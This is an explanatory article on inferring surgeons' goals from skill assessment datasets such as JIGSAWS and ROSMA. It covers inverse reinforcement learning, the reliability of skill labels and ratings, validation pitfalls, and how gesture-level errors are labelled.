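# Inferring task goals from novice and expert demonstrations in skill assessment data

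## What do skill assessment datasets record?

A skill assessment dataset contains recordings of people with different amounts of training performing the same task, along with some measure of how well each person did. Surgical educators want these recordings so that trainees can get a score and feedback without a senior surgeon watching every practice session. Roboticists want them because they also show how to do the task. Researchers call each recorded performance by one person a demonstration or a trial.

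A robot that learns from skill assessment datasets has to infer what the demonstrators were trying to do, and many of them are beginners. A beginner's recorded actions reflect both the intended goal and the beginner's limited skill.

Suppose a trainee is operating a da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's operating robot, whose instruments follow the movements of the operator's hands. The task is to drive a curved needle into a pad of mock tissue at one marked dot and out at its partner. On the first two tries, the needle goes in at a bad slant and the trainee backs it out. On the third, it passes through and comes out slightly to the left of the far dot. A machine might infer from the recording that the trainee wanted to hit the dot, but "to land slightly left of the dot" fits the final position better, and "to prick the pad three times" fits the whole recording better still. A human observer rejects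 these last two readings at once, because the observer knows what sutures are for and has seen people fumble.

The scene is invented, but such fumbling is common. Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of this exercise in *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* and noted that surgeons often needed several tries to line up the needle tip with the exit point because the fabric hid the tip.

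### JIGSAWS

Those videos come from JIGSAWS, the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set, which Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical released in 2014. It contains only about three hours of recording, but it is the field's most used public dataset. The systematic review *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* found it in 21 of 50 studies, and *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen et al., 2026) describes it as the main benchmark for surgical manipulation for over a decade. JIGSAWS is used so widely in large part because it is free to download. The motion data of commercial surgical robots is closed, which *MiDAS* (Weerasinghe, Roodabeh et al., 2026) calls a major barrier to research.

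Eight surgeons each performed three bench exercises (suturing, knot tying, and passing a needle through small rings) up to five times. A full set would have been 120 trials, but some recordings were corrupt. According to Hutchinson, Chen and Alemzadeh (2023), *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery*, 103 remain: 39 of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. Second-hand descriptions sometimes get these counts wrong. For example, Weerasinghe and colleagues' comparison table swaps the counts for knot tying and needle passing.

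*What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) describes the fixed script for the suturing exercise. The surgeon picks up the needle, brings it to the incision mark, passes it through the mock tissue between two marked targets, draws it out with the left instrument and hands it back to the right, then repeats the sequence three more times. The surgeon may not move the camera or use the clutch, which lets an operator reposition the hands without moving the instruments. A suturing trial lasts about a minute and a half and contains roughly twenty gestures, according to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention*. That paper also criticizes the data because everyone works in the same setting, in the same order, from the same camera angle. This uniformity is a weakness for a surgical product, but it helps a little in studying goals because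 everyone received the same assignment.

For every trial JIGSAWS holds stereo video and kinematic data, meaning the positions, rotations, speeds and gripper angles of the instruments over time. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) gives the breakdown. There are four manipulators: two that hold the instruments and two that the surgeon's hands move. Each supplies 19 numbers:

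- 3 for position
- 9 for the rotation matrix, which encodes orientation
- 3 for linear velocity
- 3 for angular velocity
- 1 for the angle of the gripper

The system records 76 values (four sets of 19) thirty times a second, in sync with the video. A ninety-second trial therefore produces 2,700 rows and about 205,000 numbers. These don't include the position of the needle or the target dot, so a person or program has to use the video to determine whether the trainee hit the target.

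Human annotators then divide each trial into gestures, short named units such as positioning the needle, pushing it through tissue, or pulling the suture with the left hand. The three exercises share a vocabulary of 15 gesture labels, of which suturing uses ten. These labels involve some interpretation. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov, 2021), a review, distinguishes gestures, which people make for a purpose (grabbing the needle), from smaller segments of motion that have no surgical meaning on their own (turning left). An annotator who labels four seconds of video "positioning needle" has therefore judged what the surgeon was trying to do. The judgment is usually easy, but the surgeon never confirmed it.

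JIGSAWS has two skill labels. The first is the self-reported level, which depends only on hours of robotic surgery: under 10 makes a novice, 10 to 100 an intermediate, over 100 an expert. That gives four novices, two intermediates and two experts. So whenever a study reports that "experts" in JIGSAWS do something differently, it is talking about two people, whose personal habits are hard to tell from expertise. The second label is the global rating score. For each trial an experienced surgeon marked six qualities from 1 to 5, so that totals run from 6 to 30:

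- respect for tissue
- suture and needle handling
- time and motion
- flow of operation
- overall performance
- quality of the final product

Each person has one skill level across all their trials, while each trial has its own score. The level and the scores are weakly related.

### Other collections

*A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit* (Rivas-Blanco, Pérez-del-Pulgar and colleagues, 2021) presents ROSMA, a dataset of 207 trials by twelve people on a research version of the same robot. They performed three exercises: carrying coloured sleeves from the pegs on one side of a board to the other, setting beads on pegs, and threading a ring along a wire. ROSMA logs 154 values at 50 Hz, including forces, which the JIGSAWS kinematics lack. Before the session, the team taught every participant the goal of each exercise and how errors would affect the score. No expert marks the trials.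 The score is the time in seconds plus 15 points for each dropped sleeve or bead and 10 for each dropped ring, so lower scores are better. The dataset records experience only through a questionnaire that participants filled in after the session.

*COMPASS* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2022) pools and relabels 286 existing trials of six tasks. They comprise the JIGSAWS trials, two of the ROSMA exercises and a peg-transfer exercise from a third dataset, DESK. Annotators recorded what each gripper was touching and holding, and how far the task's main object had progressed. The code 50202, for example, means that the left gripper holds a ring, the right gripper holds the needle, and the needle is in the ring. Software then converts each change of code into a small motion such as grasp, touch or push.

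The team argues against ordinary gesture labels because marking where a gesture ends requires an annotator to anticipate what the surgeon will do next, which takes surgical knowledge. Labeling which objects are touching takes much less knowledge, and consensus labels from crowd workers agreed almost perfectly with those from expert surgeons. The new labels are more dependable because they leave out the surgeon's purpose, so studying purpose requires another source of information.

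*Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury et al., 2023) is the largest dataset of this kind outside surgery. It has 740 participants in 13 cities performing 43 activities from eight fields: soccer, basketball, dance, bouldering, music, cooking, bike repair and health care. The participants wore camera glasses that also tracked their gaze, while four or five fixed cameras filmed them. The recordings total 1,286 hours of video.

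The dataset records skill in several ways. Before the task, participants answer ten survey questions, such as how many years they have done the activity and whether they have taught it. These are easier to answer consistently than "how good are you?" After the task, participants report their mistakes in a second survey. Then 52 coaches and teachers, two to five per video, score the performance from 1 to 10 and record spoken criticism, pausing about seven times per minute of footage.

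In about a tenth of the Ego-Exo4D recordings, participants explain what they are doing and why, as in a how-to video. The surgical collections above do not report anything similar. These explanations come close to a direct record of intention. However, Grauman and colleagues expect people to behave differently, and probably more slowly, while they narrate, so these recordings do not quite show the normal activity. People may also tidy up their reasons when they know that a learner will be listening.

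Surgical datasets are also growing fast. Open-H-Embodiment pools 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions, far more than JIGSAWS contains. Yet Nelson and colleagues still list failure modes among the labels the field needs. More hours of recorded motion are not enough by themselves to identify which motions went wrong, let alone what the operator meant to do.

### Goal, plan and execution

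A recording of a skilled task mixes at least three things. The goal is the result the demonstrator wanted, such as a stitch that goes in at one dot and out at the other. The plan is how they meant to achieve it, which covers the order of the gestures and the technique within each one. The execution is what their hands and instruments did.

The bad slant in the opening example could come from a poor plan or from poor execution. In the accepted technique, as Hutchinson and colleagues describe it in their error study, the surgeon grips the needle between half and two thirds of the way back from its tip, at right angles to the jaws of the gripper, and rotates it through the tissue along its curve. A trainee who has never learned this may plan the stitch poorly and push the needle sideways on purpose. Another trainee may know the technique but execute it poorly because they cannot yet turn the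 wrist smoothly enough. Both want the same stitch, and their kinematic data could look much alike.

The error study sorts mistakes in a similar way. An executional error is a failure to carry out a particular movement, such as needing several attempts to grasp the needle. A procedural error is a departure from the accepted order of gestures. These categories only roughly match execution and plan, since a surgeon may depart from the accepted order deliberately, as a matter of style, and this still counts as a procedural error.

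Corrections reveal more about a person's goal than most movements do. In their 2023 study of JIGSAWS, Hutchinson and colleagues searched for pairs of motions in which the second undoes the first, such as grasping and then releasing the same thread. Four times in the suturing trials, a surgeon pushed the needle into the fabric and pulled it back out because its orientation made the stitch too hard to finish. The surgeon was presumably unhappy with where the action was leading, so the withdrawal is evidence that the slanted entry was not the aim, though it is weaker evidence of what the aim was. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that trials with more of these reversals tended to get lower ratings in suturing and knot tying.

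The demonstrator's goal, the task instructions and the rater's values can differ from one another, so inferring the goal from the instructions or the scoring sheet will often be about right but can sometimes be wrong.

In JIGSAWS, surgeons are instructed to pass a needle between two marked dots on a pad of artificial tissue. They are rated on six qualities, including "respect for tissue". None of the six is accuracy at the dots, though "quality of the final product" is the closest. A surgeon following the instructions will work gently and slowly if they treat the pad as a patient, but not if they treat it as a timed drill.

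Raters also reward behavior that can conflict with a careful person's aim. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, raters judged needle handling by how often the surgeon had to change grip on the needle, and counted fewer changes as more skill. A trainee who regrips the needle to get the right angle therefore loses marks while trying to do it properly.

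The stated goal of ROSMA's sleeve exercise is to move the sleeves across the board, but the scoring does not always reward this. The penalty is 15 points for a dropped sleeve and one point for each second, and participants may not pick a dropped sleeve up again. A participant who would need 20 more seconds to save a slipping sleeve and place it therefore gets a better score by letting it fall. Participants knew the scoring before they began. Clumsiness is by far the most likely explanation for a dropped sleeve, but indifference to the last sleeve could also explain it, and the log does not record which was the cause.

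JIGSAWS does not record what each surgeon was trying to achieve. Its kinematic data describe how the task was carried out, its gesture labels give an annotator's interpretation of the plan, and its ratings give an observer's opinion of the result. To identify the goal, researchers have to rely on the task script and assume that all eight surgeons followed it with the same aim.

### Copying actions and inferring aims

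A machine can learn from demonstrations in two broad ways. One is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A policy trained on the trainee's trial would copy both the bad entries and the useful habit of backing out after them.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind a demonstration. It represents the goal as a reward function, a formula that gives each state or action a number, such as plus 3 for a needle that exits at the marked dot and minus 1 for every extra hole in the pad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that produces high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.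 A robot that has recovered the right reward function could, in principle, suture better than the person it learned from.

To do this with imperfect people, the machine needs some account of how a goal turns into fallible behaviour. The usual one is the softmax choice rule:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and the sum runs over every action b open to them at that moment. Q(a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a, including later rewards that follow from it. T is the choice noise. Papers often call it the temperature, or use its inverse, 1/T, and call that rationality. As T approaches zero, the person always takes the action that best serves their goal, and as T grows very large, they choose at random. At values in between, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose little, which is roughly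 how people behave.

In a simplified version of the earlier example, the trainee whose needle has gone in at a slant can only back out or push on. If the trainee cares about accuracy, backing out might have a Q of 2 and pushing on a Q of 1. With T = 1, the probability of backing out is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. For another trainee who mainly wants to finish, the two values are swapped and the probability of backing out is 0.27.

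The trainee in the example met this choice twice and backed out both times. Suppose that the two aims seemed equally likely beforehand, and treat the two choices as independent. The odds in favour of accuracy are then (0.73/0.27)², or about 7 to 1. That is inverse reinforcement learning in miniature. The answer depends heavily on T:

| Choice noise T | Accuracy-minded trainee backs out | Hurried trainee backs out | Odds for accuracy after two withdrawals |
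|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 3,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | about 1.6 to 1 |

Two withdrawals nearly establish what a steady-handed trainee was trying to do, but they provide almost no evidence of a very erratic trainee's goal. A system that infers goals therefore also needs an estimate of the trainee's skill, so the skill labels in these datasets might help.

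The softmax rule models skill crudely, though. It uses a single number, T, to represent hand tremor, lapses of attention and bad decisions, and treats them all as independent random errors. But a trainee who has learned the wrong needle angle makes the same mistake on every stitch. Because the rule has no term for mistaken beliefs, a system that relies on it will infer that the trainee prefers that angle.

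## Do the skill labels measure skill?

The softmax rule needs a value for the choice noise T, and the obvious source is the skill label, with T set low for an expert and high for a novice. This only works if people labeled as more skilled perform the task better. JIGSAWS can be used to check this because it has one label based on experience and another based on performance. If both measure skill, they should roughly agree, but they don't in two of the three exercises.

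### Experience against ratings

Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, averaged the global rating scores, out of 30, at each self-reported level:

| Exercise | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot tying | 10.7 | 17.1 | 17.7 |
| Needle passing | 16.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Suturing | 17.5 | 25.1 | 16.3 |

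In knot tying, ratings rise with skill level about as expected. In needle passing the order is reversed, with novices rated three and a half points higher than experts. In suturing, intermediates are rated far above the others and experts are rated lowest. The rank correlation between level and rating is statistically significant only in knot tying, where it is a moderate 0.55. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

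Hendricks and colleagues conclude that performance in JIGSAWS is "unrelated to the number of hours of operator training", with p < 0.005. This interprets the p-value backwards. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the scores in one group tend to rank above those in another, so a small p-value is evidence that the groups differ. Their smallest p-values mark differences between skill levels: 0.0007 for novices against experts in knot tying, and 0.0005 for novices against intermediates in suturing. Their table gives good support to their weaker claim that hours of training are a poor guide to proficiency in this dataset.

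The p-value for the knot-tying difference overstates the evidence, though, because the test treats all 26 trials as independent. They come from only four novices and two experts, and trials by the same surgeon tend to be similar. Suppose that each surgeon instead gets one average score, and that both experts beat all four novices. There are 15 ways to choose two people out of six, so chance alone would put the two experts on top one time in 15. That is a p-value of 0.067, or 0.13 if the test also counts the opposite extreme, as is usual. A rank test that compares surgeons rather than trials can therefore never find a difference between novices and experts in JIGSAWS that is significant at the 0.05 level, however large the gap. The dataset is too small to show whether experience helps.

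Three common measures of motion are the time taken, the length of the path the hands travel, and the number of separate movements. None of them separates the skill levels consistently across the exercises. In suturing, path length and number of movements separate novices from experts only for the left hand, while in knot tying the number of movements separates them only for the right. The measures also have no consistent relationship with the ratings. In suturing, ratings rise with the amount of left-hand movement and fall with the amount of right-hand movement. All eight surgeons are right-handed, so perhaps the better-rated ones used their weaker hand more, but with eight people this could easily be personal style.

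Hendricks and colleagues offer several explanations for why experts scored badly on a beginner's exercise. The rules banned camera movement, which experienced surgeons may rely on more. The exercises may be too unlike surgery, or the rater may have had little practice at judging them. Another possibility, which matters more for inferring goals, is that the experts were not trying to do what the rater was marking. Someone with over 100 hours on the robot might regard a bench exercise as a formality and hurry through it. A rating of 12 would then partly reflect a different aim, and a learner that attributed it entirely to clumsiness would infer the wrong skill level as well as the wrong goal.

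### What the raters responded to

The per-trial ratings seem to be the better label because they at least describe the performance. But a single cardiac surgeon gave all of them, so without a second rater we can't tell how much they depend on that surgeon's taste. Some other datasets handle this better. *LASANA*, a collection of videos of laparoscopic (keyhole) training exercises, rescales each rater's marks so that harsh and lenient markers count equally, then averages three independent ratings per video.

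Hendricks and colleagues defend the JIGSAWS rater on two grounds. The rater, a surgeon, scored the videos without knowing who was operating. The ratings also correlate with the instruments' motion. Trials with larger and more varied accelerations tend to have higher ratings, with an exception in needle passing. Hendricks and colleagues suggest this is because confident operators switch more quickly into their next move.

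The pattern does show that the rater was responding consistently to something, but that could be pace. *Analysis and Control of Temporal Biases in Surgical Skill Evaluation* (Kelly, 2020) describes an experiment in which online raters watched ten videos of a peg-transfer exercise, five by novices and five by experts, at speeds from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. The raters saw more skill in the faster versions, although the hands followed the same path, and the increase was larger for the experts. Kelly found a similar bias with videos of real robotic operations. The effect may be smaller in JIGSAWS, since speed may influence a surgeon less than a paid online worker. Still, "time and motion" is one of the six qualities on the JIGSAWS scoring sheet, so pace affects the score even without any bias.

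Ratings can also change when new raters score the same video. Kelly trained a program to tell the best-rated fifth of performances from the worst-rated fifth, and it disagreed with the ratings on five suturing and peg-transfer videos. Kelly then had 40 new raters score each of those videos, and three of the five no longer fell in their original group. Kelly takes this as a sign that some of the original labels were wrong. That may be true, but a performance selected for an extreme score will usually get a less extreme one the second time, whether or not the program disagreed with its label. The new scores also covered a narrower range, so Kelly had to rescale them to match the original range before comparing.

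### Recognizing skill or recognizing the surgeon

Researchers often report accuracies at or near 100% for programs that classify the JIGSAWS surgeons by level. These accuracies are suspiciously high, given how poorly the levels match the performances. The way researchers test the programs explains much of this.

JIGSAWS comes with two validation schemes. In leave-one-supertrial-out, researchers train a program on all but one of each surgeon's repetitions and test it on the one they held back. They do this five times, once for each repetition. In leave-one-user-out, they train on seven surgeons and test on the eighth. They do this eight times, holding out a different surgeon each time.

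*Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first scheme is so easy to pass. Each surgeon has the same level in every trial, and the program has already seen that surgeon, labeled with that level, during training. Surgeons differ in tempo and in how they handle the instruments, so it isn't hard for the program to recognize each one and assign the level it saw in training. It could get every trial right without having learned anything about skill.

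Their own program got every trial right under this scheme, in all three exercises and all twelve versions they tried. When they held out whole surgeons, the accuracy of these versions ranged from 75% to 97.3%, and the best version averaged 96.9%.

A comparison of earlier programs by Hendricks and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One program, which used only kinematic data, identified the level with 100% accuracy in every exercise, but its predicted ratings had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.65 with the real ones. A program that recognizes people would be likely to produce these results, because each person has one level but their rating changes from trial to trial.

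Even the 96.9% needs some caution, because it comes from the best of twelve versions, which Rezaei and colleagues picked by its results on the held-out surgeons. Nine of the twelve scored exactly six eighths (75%) or seven eighths (87.5%) in each exercise. A program would get those figures if it classified every trial by six or seven of the surgeons correctly and every trial by the others wrongly. In effect, the test has a sample of eight people. When the held-out surgeon is one of the two experts, the program has to learn what expertise looks like from the other one alone.

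Many newer programs predict the rating instead of the level. Researchers usually score them by rank correlation with the real ratings. The table below compares results under the two schemes.

| Program | What it predicts | Surgeon seen in training | Surgeon held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, best version | Level, all exercises | 100% | 96.9% |
| *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) | Rating, all exercises | 0.92 | 0.89 |
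| *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, video program with memory | Rating, suturing | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Same study, video program without memory | Rating, suturing | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Same study, weakest kinematic program | Rating, suturing | 0.56 | −0.01 |

The video program without memory ranked first of seven in its study under the first scheme but sixth under the second. Choosing a program by its first-scheme score would therefore have meant picking one that performs poorly on people it wasn't trained on. *SurgFusion-Net*, which combines video with motion estimates and instrument outlines, lists an older method based on motion features that falls even further, with its correlation in suturing dropping from 0.64 under the first scheme to 0.10 under the second.

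The two columns of correlations measure somewhat different abilities. When researchers hold out one repetition, the test set contains one trial from each surgeon, and a program that has learned each surgeon's usual rating can rank those trials well. When they hold out a surgeon, the test set contains at most five trials, all by someone absent from the training data, and the program has to rank that person's attempts against each other. SurgFusion-Net's 0.89 on held-out surgeons is therefore impressive, because recognizing the surgeon would not help. But the figure is noisy. Swapping two adjacent trials in an otherwise perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation to 0.9, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.12. The figure also measures agreement with ratings given by one surgeon, so a program could score well by learning that rater's preferences.

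Kinematic data alone usually does worse than video in these comparisons, and *Model selection and real-time skill assessment* gives a plausible reason. While a surgeon pulled the suture, the paper's kinematic program often raised its estimate of the surgeon's skill, apparently because the pull was smooth, while the video program lowered its estimate. The video showed the tissue stretching, sometimes badly enough to risk a tear, but the kinematic data doesn't include the tissue.

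Some recent results avoid the shortcut by design, and others leave it open:

- Choksi, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic assessment of robotic suturing utilizing computer vision in a dry-lab simulation*, recorded 27 surgeons on two suturing exercises and always tested on surgeons whom the program had not seen. It told proficient surgeons from trainees with 66.7% accuracy. "Proficient" here meant experience of 50 robotic cases, which two senior surgeons then confirmed from the video.
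- SurgFusion-Net also reached correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 on two collections of real operations, but its researchers split those videos at random, so the same surgeon could appear in both training and testing.
- *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation* (2026), a project on how nurses change dressings, first tried two existing kinds of video program on JIGSAWS and reported 95.5% and 90.1%. It used five folds, whereas holding out each surgeon in turn takes eight, and its table calls the figures training accuracy. They are poor evidence about strangers.
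- *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter scheme than either of the standard two. It trains on other data and then scores the JIGSAWS suturing and knot-tying trials on six qualities that its program never met in training.

The study by Choksi and colleagues has more than three times as many surgeons as JIGSAWS, and its accuracy of 66.7% is thirty percentage points below the best JIGSAWS figure for held-out surgeons. The exercises, labels and programs also differ, so the number of surgeons may not explain the gap. But 66.7% is probably the safer estimate of how accurately a program of this kind would rate a surgeon it wasn't trained on.

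Hendricks and colleagues propose another test, training on two of the exercises and testing on the third. This would show whether a program has learned something more general than how to judge suturing. The shortcut would remain, since the same eight surgeons performed all three exercises, although recognizing a person's suturing habits in their knot tying is presumably harder.

### Ratings and patient outcomes

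A rating that reflects a rater's taste could still be valuable if patients of highly rated surgeons did better. Testing this requires evidence from real operations. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (Birkmeyer and colleagues, 2013), the classic source, found more complications among the patients of weight-loss surgeons whose peers rated them lower. Researchers still cite it, as Choksi and colleagues do for the statement that surgical performance is key to good patient outcomes.

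A later study, *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026), found no clear link between rated skill and complications in 164 robotic operations on the esophagus, stomach, liver and pancreas at four hospitals. At least two trained raters scored each video blind, on a scale from 5 to 25. Just over half of the patients had a complication. Each extra point of rated skill was associated with 22% higher odds of a complication, the opposite of the expected direction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% lower to 84% higher odds.

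The interval is wide enough to include a useful protective effect, so the paper's title is too strong. The main problem is that the scores varied too little to reveal much about the effect of skill. They averaged 19.9 with a standard deviation of 0.86, so most operations scored within a point of the average.

Favazza and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the operation. The odds of complications rose about 52% with each additional hour, and lower-rated operations tended to be longer. If poor technique harms patients partly by prolonging the operation, adjusting for length hides some of the harm. Leaving length out would cause a different problem, because difficult cases take longer and go wrong more often whoever operates.

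Small studies in particular settings do find a link between skill ratings and complications. The systematic review *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* describes a study of 22 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian hospital, in which low technical skill was associated with complications during the procedure. Twenty-two cases is very few, and a rater who sees a complication may lower the surgeon's score because of it.

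Ratings probably give some information about harm to patients, at least when surgeons differ widely in skill. The same can't be assumed for JIGSAWS, where one rater marked work on bench models and there are no outcomes to compare the marks with.

### Weighting demonstrations by expertise

A learner that trusts the self-reported levels can end up relying on the worse demonstrations. Suppose that it counts each expert trial three times, each intermediate trial twice and each novice trial once. The average rating of what it learns from then changes as follows:

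| Exercise | All trials count equally | Weighted by level |
|---|---|---|
| Knot tying | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| Suturing | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Needle passing | 14.3 | 13.6 |

The weighting helps in knot tying, has almost no effect in suturing and makes results worse in needle passing. It also gives the two experts 43% to 50% of the total weight in every exercise, so their personal habits will look like features of the task.

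The damage can be greater when the label sets the choice noise, T. A lower T makes the learner take each action as stronger evidence of the goal. A learner that assigns a low T to anyone labeled an expert will treat a careless expert's slips as deliberate choices and build them into the reward function. If it assigns a higher T to the intermediates, it will also discount the suturing trials that the rater scored highest.

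Using each trial's own rating avoids this mistake, and some evidence suggests that the ratings identify more informative trials. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment* trained separate programs on suturing trials with different marks, and those trained on trials marked 1 were the worst at scoring everybody else. But those programs predicted ratings, and a trial that helps with that may not be a good guide to what the surgeon wanted. If the rater favors speed, as Kelly's raters did, the learner will give extra weight to people who hurried and may infer that finishing quickly was part of the goal.

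## Which mistakes do novices and experts make?

A rating or an experience level describes a whole trial, but most trials mix good movements with bad ones. Labels that mark individual mistakes would be more useful to a learning algorithm, because it could discount those movements and rely on the rest. In the error study mentioned earlier, Hutchinson and colleagues labeled mistakes gesture by gesture for two of the three JIGSAWS exercises, suturing and needle passing. Later programs that detect errors in JIGSAWS train on these labels.

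### Executional errors

The team cut the videos into clips, one per gesture. Two or three annotators with experience in robotic surgery or suturing watched each clip and looked for four kinds of executional error:

- several attempts at the same movement
- a dropped needle
- a badly oriented needle, which they looked for only in the two gestures that can change how the gripper holds it
- a needle or instrument out of the camera's view

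The final labels reflect the annotators' consensus, and a clip with even one error counted as erroneous. By this standard 46% of the 750 suturing gestures and 31% of the 513 needle-passing gestures contained an executional error. The rates vary a lot between gestures:

| Gesture | Suturing | Needle passing | Most common error in suturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the needle | 28% | 37% | Several attempts |
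| Positioning the needle | 13% | 47% | Several attempts |
| Pushing the needle through | 50% | 15% | Several attempts, or not following the needle's curve |
| Pulling the suture with the left hand | 74% | 41% | Out of view |
| Passing the needle from left to right | 60% | 28% | Badly oriented needle |
| Orienting the needle | 58% | 11% | Badly oriented needle |

Dropped needles, probably the first mistake a layperson would think of, happened only three times in each exercise.

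Which gesture is difficult depends on the target. Surgeons had more trouble positioning the needle in needle passing than in suturing, because the eye of a ring is smaller than a dot on fabric. The same eight surgeons made errors in 47% of positioning gestures in needle passing and 13% in suturing. In suturing, the push was harder because the needle tip was hidden. A model that gives each person a single value of choice noise can't represent these differences.

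Executional errors tracked the self-reported levels in suturing but not in needle passing, which is no great surprise given how unreliable those levels are.

Suturing trials with more executional errors also took longer (correlation 0.84). Much of this correlation is to be expected, since a second attempt at grasping the needle takes time and a longer trial usually contains more gestures that could go wrong. Because the study counted errors per trial and not per gesture, the correlation doesn't show that slower surgeons were more likely to get any particular gesture wrong. Needle passing, which had fewer trials and fewer errors, showed no significant correlation.

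### Several attempts at one movement

A clumsy trial can reveal more about a surgeon's small aims than a fluent one, because repeated attempts are unusually good evidence of what a person was trying to do. When a surgeon reaches for the needle and misses, the kinematic data show the right gripper open and close, then open and close again. The attempts end when the gripper holds the needle, so holding it was probably the aim. If the surgeon had succeeded the first time, nothing would mark that grasp as important among the many other smooth movements in the recording.

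A failed attempt is less informative about larger aims than about immediate ones. A surgeon who tries three times to grasp the needle wants to hold it, but would want that whether the larger aim was a neat stitch or a quick finish.

It is also hard to tell why someone didn't make another attempt. In the suturing task of *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025), participants could carry on after misplacing the needle. Someone who leaves a misplaced stitch alone may be satisfied with it, may not have noticed the mistake, or may have decided that fixing it wasn't worth the time.

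Surgeons may repeat an action intentionally to get the result they want, although the JIGSAWS error labels count repeated attempts as errors. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Think Step by Step*, which describes a program they built to detect these errors from video. For example, a surgeon may need to let go of the needle and grasp it again to reorient it.

The JIGSAWS labels also merge two mistakes that suggest different things about intent. In the pushing gesture, annotators found it very hard to tell several attempts from a needle that moved sideways instead of along its curve, so they used one label for both. That label covers 80 cases in this gesture, just over half of the 156 "multiple attempts" in suturing. A second push suggests that the first did not do what the surgeon wanted, whereas a single sideways push may be what a surgeon with poor technique had planned.

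*SEDMamba* (Xu, Sirajudeen and colleagues, 2024) labels errors in real operations and defines repeated attempts more exactly. The error runs from the end of the first attempt to the end of the successful one. The failed first attempt therefore counts as normal, and the successful attempt counts as part of the error. If demonstrations were filtered to keep only the "normal" frames, a robot trained on them would learn from the failed attempt and not from the successful one. Annotators must also decide which attempt succeeded, so they have to assume what the surgeon was trying to do before they can mark the error.

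### Pulling the suture out of view

The most common error in the suturing trials was pulling the suture so far that the instrument left the camera's view, which happened in 120 of the 163 left-hand pulls. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest a likely cause was the ban on moving the camera, so the error probably has little to do with clumsiness. They add that surgeons could have kept the instrument in view by pulling the suture hand over hand or by using the pulley method.

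Evidence from real operations, in which surgeons can move the camera, supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues annotated 48 videos of suturing during robotic prostate removal. A needle or instrument was out of view in 260 of the 2,507 errors, or about 10%, compared with 40% in JIGSAWS suturing. Part of the gap arises because Xu and colleagues used 24 error types, compared with four for JIGSAWS. But even among the types that resemble those four, out-of-view errors make up at most about a quarter. Xu and colleagues also counted 162 cases of poor camera control, a mistake the JIGSAWS surgeons could not make.

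The surgeons probably wanted to pull the suture through and accepted losing sight of the instrument. The pull was deliberate and it worked. The annotators objected to the instrument leaving the camera's view, a side effect that would be risky in a patient but does little harm on a fabric pad. A learner that treats frequent behavior as preferred behavior would instead infer that surgeons like to work off camera.

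### Departures from the accepted order

Hutchinson and colleagues found procedural errors from each trial's gesture labels, so annotators did not need to watch the videos again. They used graphs of accepted gesture orders from earlier work, in which arrows lead from each gesture to those that commonly follow it, and added one arrow to the suturing graph. Their program goes through the labels in order and flags any transition without an arrow in the graph, as well as any gesture missing from the graph.

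For example, after pulling the suture through with the left hand, a surgeon normally passes the needle to the right hand before positioning it for the next stitch. If the labels go straight from pulling to positioning, the program records a procedural error.

In suturing, the program flagged departures from the accepted order in 6 of 10 trials by experts (60%), 2 of 10 by intermediates and 10 of 19 by novices (53%), so experts departed from it about as often as novices. In needle passing, it flagged experts most often, in 6 of 9 trials, compared with 5 of 8 for intermediates and 4 of 11 for novices. A learner that used these flags to identify the least skilled surgeons would do badly.

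However, the experts' departures differed from the novices'. One of the two experts repeatedly went straight from tightening the suture with the right hand to dropping it at the end of the exercise. No other surgeon did this, and Hutchinson and colleagues judged it harmless. Since each expert performed five suturing trials, this habit could account for up to five of the six flagged trials. The novices' departures followed no particular pattern.

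When a surgeon repeats the same odd transition across trials, that is good evidence of a choice. If the surgeon has a one in ten chance of making the transition by accident in any trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of making it by accident in three trials in a row is one in a thousand. A regular departure like this probably reflects a plan, but the plan may still be a poor way to reach the goal, because people also repeat bad habits and act consistently on mistaken beliefs.

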